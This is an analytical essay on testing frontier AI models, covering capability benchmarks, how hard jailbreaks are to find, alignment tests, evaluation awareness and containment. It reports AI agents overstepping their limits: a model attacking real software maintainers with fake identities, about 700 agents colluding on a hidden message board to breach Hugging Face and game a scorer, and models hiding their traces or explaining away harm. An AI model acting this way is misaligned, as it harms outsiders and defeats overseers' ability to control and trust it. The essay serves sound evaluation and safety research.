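Once a model passes nearly all of even a good test, its score shows that it is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require, but not how much more capable it is. This matters most to a developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, because the developer needs to show a test that the model fails.

METR, a US nonprofit that independently evaluates frontier models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the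 model works for two hours.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). By April, the set already had too few long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR could say little more about Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon than "at least 16 hours", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

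Longer tasks are an obvious remedy, but they are expensive because people have to do them too. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

METR nevertheless built harder tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks. At that rate, if a test's hardest tasks are eight times longer than models can manage today, models would catch up in about 11 months. If the cost of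 human comparisons rises in proportion to task length, keeping pace with the models will double that cost every 3.6 months.

These abilities matter for safety because they help determine whether AI can speed up AI research, which OpenAI tracks as self-improvement. But research also requires judgement, which is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR used to test it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For now, testers can't rely on models to invent better tests.

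Measurements of real work also suggest that the 27-hour figure should be interpreted with care. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an agent that can finish a well-defined task lasting more than a day evidently can't be relied on for research tasks that would take a person a few hours. Both sets of measurements show rapid improvement, but a developer could misjudge its agents' abilities by looking only at the set that suits it.

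UK AISI responded to such problems on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers are training and evaluating models. These gaps matter partly because a model changes throughout its training, so a result for an early version may not hold for the one that people eventually use. UK AISI plans to develop the practices with industry, which suggests that some are not ready to use.

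A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks an ability can act as if the model has it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against such misuse and against theft of the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) counts the model among releases that "crossed" new thresholds for such weapons, although Anthropic had not established that it did.

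Active Site's trial began about a month later, and the models it offered included the Claude Opus 4 series. Although the trial's modest results might suggest that Anthropic was too cautious, the decision was reasonable given what the company knew at the time. The results came out nine months after the release, and they don't show what a more skilled user could have done. A missed danger could also kill many people, whereas unneeded safeguards cost money and frustrate some honest biologists.

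### How hard the safeguards are to get past

Once a model is treated as dangerous, safety depends on its safeguards, so testers switch them back on and try to defeat them. UK AISI's account of its research explains that these can include refusal training, monitoring, and rules that reserve the most capable systems for vetted users. Testers have to try each safeguard separately to find the weak ones, and then all of them together, because an attacker has to get past the whole set.

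One measure of a safeguard's strength is how much work an expert needs to do to get past it. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a way around a model's safety rules that works for many different requests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that the time they needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined, and the strength of those safeguards varied between companies.

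The seven hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak would stop most people who are merely curious, and would give the developer time to notice and close a suspicious account. It is much less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, and if the person who finds a jailbreak shares it, others may not have to repeat the work. Automation could reduce the effort further. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

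The hours testers take to break a safeguard are only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires, since somebody else might find a quicker way. Capability tests can also miss part of what a model can do. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, so they compound.

*Coverage* is the range of topics, languages and types of use in which the safeguards work. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, which summarizes the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, notes that weaknesses remain, particularly outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse. A strong result for biology is therefore little evidence that a developer's safeguards work against fraud or cyberattacks.

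One reason not to apply the strictest filter everywhere is that it can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose people ask a model ten million harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 in every 100 blocked questions would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but any filter for rare misuse involves the same trade-off, so testers should report how many honest users it blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

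After a developer fixes a weakness, testers have to test the model again. The fix may stop the exact attack they reported but not a close variation. It may also weaken another safeguard or block more harmless requests. The retest should repeat the old attacks, try variations the developer has not seen, and include some people who did not work on the original problem. The developer should repeat it for each new version of the model, because further training can undo a fix.

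These safeguards don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove its refusal training and run it without filters. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it removed the targeted abilities with little damage to others, but that further training might restore the removed abilities. Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can delay misuse. In 2026, UK AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

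## Testing how a model behaves and whether the result carries over to real use

A model that can break into a company's network might never try to. A *behaviour test* measures what a model tends to do when it has tools, a goal and an opportunity to cause harm. A parent can find out whether an eight-year-old is able to climb the fence around the garden pool by asking him to try. To find out whether he will climb it when his ball is in the water, the parent has to leave the ball there and watch without being noticed.

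Researchers also call these tests alignment evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines *alignment* as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set for it. AISI considers alignment much harder to test than capability. Testers can openly ask a model for its best effort when measuring capability, but to test alignment they need to see how it ordinarily behaves, which may change if the model detects the test.

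### The parts of a behaviour test

Testers start with a scenario, usually an ordinary job. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab to see whether they would sabotage research on AI safety. The model also needs permissions broad enough to do damage. In a similar Anthropic scenario, the agent can edit code, run experiments and write to researchers.

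Next, the testers add something that makes misconduct attractive, such as a file containing the answers or an obstacle to finishing the job. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a small obstacle that arose by accident. A user asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, to rewrite some code. The job required deleting files, but the user forgot to give the model a tool for that, so it emptied the files instead.

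Testers have to decide what counts as misconduct. Anthropic distinguishes models that secretly change the work from models that intervene without permission but say so, a difference that a pass-or-fail score would not show. Because a model may act differently each time, testers run a scenario repeatedly and report a rate. They can then change one detail, such as whether the notes describe the victim as a real person, and see whether that affects the rate.

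Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models, although two of them often refused to help with the safety research. But AISI found that a later model, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

### The attack on a software project

A capability test in 2026 produced revealing evidence about how models behave. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. To measure the models' full capability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

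In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes. It then wrongly concluded that a project on the code-sharing website GitHub supplied software to the simulated network, and tried a *supply-chain attack*, hiding malicious code in software that the victim will later install. It submitted the code as an ordinary bug fix and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer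 warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add malicious code again.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

AISI's set-up partly explains this. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part of the network in seven of ten runs with such instructions. But agents also targeted real people in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

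It was unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but Mythos 5 still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

### Replaying the attack

To investigate, AISI replayed the worst run from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its work into notes, because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited those notes and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses from GitHub and its users.

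The original notes had called the people "personas", so the researchers used neutral wording in every replay. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and counted preparing a harmful action as an attack.

Even with all 16 clarifications about who would get hurt, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. Operators would normally put such an order in the task instructions, where it might work better than in the model's own notes.

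The researchers paused the task and asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered both questions correctly, but it would still attack if they let the task continue.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

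Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 17%, it assumed that the exercise had authorised the attack, and argued that the target must be staged because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider.

Järviniemi and colleagues found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. The one-sidedness is good evidence of a bias, but their explanation is more speculative because they lacked detailed information about the training.

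### Anthropic's own replays

Anthropic replayed the incident separately, and a warning worked much better in one of its experiments. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. But once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

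The two organisations' results are more compatible than they first appear. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 had already begun the attack by posting a fake bug report containing hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum", because the model became convinced from its own progress notes that its plan was sound. Warnings would appear to work in a test of only the model's first decision, but not in one that started halfway through.

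Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen this in any internal evaluation. Its own tests had therefore missed a behaviour that appeared within 43 runs of an outside hacking exercise. Anthropic also said that the filters on its general-release models would have blocked the attack immediately. But according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it acknowledged that the underlying failures may not be specific to cyber incidents.

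### How other models compared

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI created 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with notes about earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far the model went in attacking outsiders, up to trying to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues report these results for eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
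|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

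Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well attack, and the attack rate did rise in OpenAI's later models. GPT-5.5 also frequently continued the attack in the replays of the July incident, where much of the work was already done.

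The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three quarters of its runs reached a length limit before they finished. Opus 5 both simulated the outside world and classified the results, including its own. This could affect small differences between scores, but hardly the one between 60% and 1%.

The rate for a single model also varies greatly from test to test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5.1 and two other newer models began the July attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. All three tests show improvement,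 but none of their rates is a safe estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*.

AISI used two methods to measure models' awareness that they were being tested. It searched their *chain of thought*, the working text a model writes before it acts, for suspicions that the exercise was an alignment test, and found them in 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It also asked the models afterwards what the exercise had been for, and 45% of Mythos 5's answers described an alignment test. The 2% figure may be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and the 45% figure may be too high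 because the question itself may prompt the idea. Newer Anthropic models scored much higher on awareness than Mythos 5.

Other tests give quite different rates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The scenarios differed, so the 2% figure does not show that Mythos 5 was less perceptive than Mythos Preview.

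Some arithmetic shows why awareness makes a good result hard to interpret. If a model recognises a share *a* of its runs as tests, then

observed rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the test runs it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of runs, testers will see an attack rate of about 59%. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see 6%. The measured rate has fallen nearly tenfold, but the model is just as likely to attack when it thinks the work is real.

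By the same equation, awareness alone could lower the rate from 60% to the 0.3% AISI measured for Mythos 5.1 only if the model recognised 99.5% of the runs as tests and never attacked in those runs. That seems extreme, so better training probably explains part of the improvement. But nobody can yet measure unspoken recognition well enough to say how much.

A model may also behave worse because it treats its surroundings as simulated, since an attack with no real target may appear harmless. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% could therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet.

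Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 produced such a statement about a real person. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real use. A model that misbehaves whenever it classifies its situation as simulated will therefore sometimes misbehave in real use.

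### Getting closer to real use

Testers can make scenarios more realistic by removing the clues that give a test away, but this is hard to do. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in April 2026 in which an AI agent inside a sealed-off environment identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. Real incidents are a useful source of realistic scenarios. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an earlier exercise, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a section on this kind of conduct in the newer model's system card (the developer's published account of how it tested the model). However, later models may have been trained on accounts of a famous incident and recognise a test based on it.

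Developers can also restart a model partway through a recorded session of ordinary work and see what it does next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that this model was less destructive than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic did this with transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. In a separate test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. The improvement is more credible because the two methods agree, at least for this kind of mistake. Ordinary sessions contain few opportunities for a severe attack, so they reveal much less about whether a model would carry one out.

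Someone also has to notice misconduct in the records. Järviniemi and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The Institute for Security and Technology still wants control to rely less on tests before release and more on staged release and live monitoring. That would produce evidence from real use, but some of it would come only after a model had done something wrong.

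Finally, researchers can examine the activity inside a model instead of what it writes. Transformer describes how an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the traces, which it described as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers found that internal patterns they associate with concealment were active at the time. This method might also detect a model that recognises a test without saying so. However, the labels on such patterns are the researchers' interpretations, and it is easier to find a pattern linked to concealment than to show that a model has none.

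## When the test itself causes harm

When testers measure a model's hacking ability, they turn off its filters and give it a hacker's tools. The test environment then has to contain whatever the model does, because little else would stop it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In the swimming pool example, it is safe to let an eight-year-old try to climb the fence only because an adult is by the water.

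Nobody knows in advance how strong the containment needs to be, since the test is meant to find out how capable the model is. Testers also can't seal the environment completely if the agents need outside software. OpenAI let its agents install software from a shared in-house store and gave some of them limited access to the web. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

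Repeating a test many times adds to the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If an agent breaks out in one run in 10,000, an evaluation with 30,000 runs will have three break-outs on average.

### The attack on Hugging Face

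In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an exam of 898 hacking tasks. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
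| Late May | Agents were using the software store as a message board and had reached the internet without permission. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the exam and the message board, and on-call staff judged that the run need not stop. |
| 4 to 6 July | The store crashed under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and closed the gaps it knew about. |
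| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems. This set off an alert, and OpenAI began to stop the exam. |
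| 20 to 21 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, told the company, and then told the public. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

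METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

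Much of this seems to have started with impossible tasks. The exam has 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model has ever solved, but they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

Testers need difficult tasks and generous time limits to find out where a model's ability ends, but these conditions also push agents to look for other ways to complete the tasks. Testers can remove impossible tasks, though METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether anyone could exploit a given software flaw.

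### The warnings OpenAI had

The general danger was well known by July. OpenAI itself had warned of sandbox escapes in 2025. In early 2026, it joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study, and METR published the results in May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

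For that study, METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* attributes 18 of them to METR's own capability evaluations, 24 to public documents, and two to companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide what it had done.

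The collection shows that such behaviour has happened repeatedly, but not how common it is. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating because they were the most interesting. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. METR also can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

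METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. OpenAI already had a system that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents and less on research runs such as the exam. OpenAI says its current, expanded system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack, so it ought to catch the same attack.

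The specific warnings were harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. A hacking test is bound to set off alarms for detecting hackers, so the staff on call on 27 June may have thought the test was working as intended. OpenAI also calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and a responder used to judging one agent at a time could easily have underestimated a group of 1,200.

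People at OpenAI had the important facts. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and the internet, and the responders on 27 June also knew about the message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered.

Resuming the exam on 7 July may have mattered more than failing to stop it on 27 June. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the software store. It repaired the store and reported the flaw to the software's maker, as it would after any ordinary break-in, but this did not undo the agents' training. The agents in the restarted exam still tended to look for a way out, and they found a new one within about a day. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the message board and the internet were open to them, and it later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

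OpenAI's account stresses the bad luck of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the dangerous actions. This gives its customers some reassurance but is little evidence about the safety of the tests, since OpenAI had removed those safeguards to run them. The company does concede that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

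Journalists were harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and notes that the company did not learn of the breach for a week. She also criticises OpenAI for not publishing the instructions it gave the agents, which would help show whether it had told them to leave outsiders alone.

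The evidence mostly supports the critics, but nobody outside OpenAI has established why its staff let the evaluation continue. METR's agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

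OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 hacking-test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's instructions said that these tests had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude could therefore reach real systems without breaking out. One exercise used a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In each of four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and continued after recognising that the system was real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

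In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

This review missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR. That delay of about seven months is worrying, because the company's own model had broken into someone's systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and, reassuringly, found nothing else as serious.

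Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it was also naming two alignment failures. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 also suggested that alignment was part of the problem.

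In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. This means three of the leading developers had the same kind of accident, so it is hard to blame one company's carelessness.

### A false tip about a murder

Tests unrelated to hacking can also affect outsiders. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form and submitted it.

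The tip described seeing someone who matched the suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone.

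A spam filter caught the AI model's false homicide tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, disclosed several cases, including the tip. Claude had also submitted other sensitive forms, used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, and accessed data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In most of them, Claude had worked around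 a restriction when it could not finish a task, which is a milder form of what the agents did in July.

Some of these incidents happened outside tests. In one case, a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September.

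In several of these incidents, outsiders provided the last safeguard. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, the public software library removed Mythos 5's package, and a police spam filter stopped the false tip. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test, and a smaller organisation might not have had such safeguards.

### Safer places to test

OpenAI stopped the exam and, on 25 July, all training and use of the research model. It also delayed the release of Astra. Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both companies were slowing down in places, but neither was stopping.

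Anthropic and OpenAI also rebuilt their test environments. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and that a company-wide security effort begun in April had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It now has a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has restricted its agents' routes to the internet and added separate layers of isolation, so that an agent that breaches one barrier should still be contained by the others.

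OpenAI's most useful change may be that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to justify continuing. The rule will interrupt some harmless tests, but that seems a minor drawback when the tests involve an agent that can break into other companies.

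Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default and to check the connection before every evaluation. They should confirm that the tasks are solvable and watch the model's reasoning and network activity during the run. They should also write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model falsely told that it has no internet access can treat real targets as part of the exercise.

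In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. The suspension protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less like real use, where agents browse the live web. A model may also recognise a test more easily when the web is missing or fake. Testers can recover some realism with copies of real websites, though one of the unwanted government forms went through after a practice copy failed to load.

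### Harm before release

The known damage from these incidents was limited, and releasing a model without knowing that it can do such things would be worse. But a model can hurt people outside the company while it is still being tested, which those who talk about testing "before release" tend to overlook. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the outside checks that Hassabis proposes would not have applied to it.

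The danger to outsiders began during training in the spring, when OpenAI gave a capable model tools and a possible route to the internet. A developer therefore needs some evidence about a model before it runs the tests meant to provide that evidence. It can get some from a smaller trial. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment before the real evaluation, with no internet access, under close human supervision, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Such a trial can miss a weakness that only a thousand agents working together would find, but it gives testers a chance to discover a gap while another barrier still contains the model.

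## What a clean test result proves about rare harms

If testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does the thing they fear, the result limits how common the failure can be, but less tightly than most people would guess. Surgeons face the same problem when they have performed an operation many times without a particular disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that after *n* operations without the disaster, its probability could still be as high as 3/*n*.

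### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown chance that a single trial ends in failure. Each trial is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

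p ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. This table applies it to a model that people use a billion times a day:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

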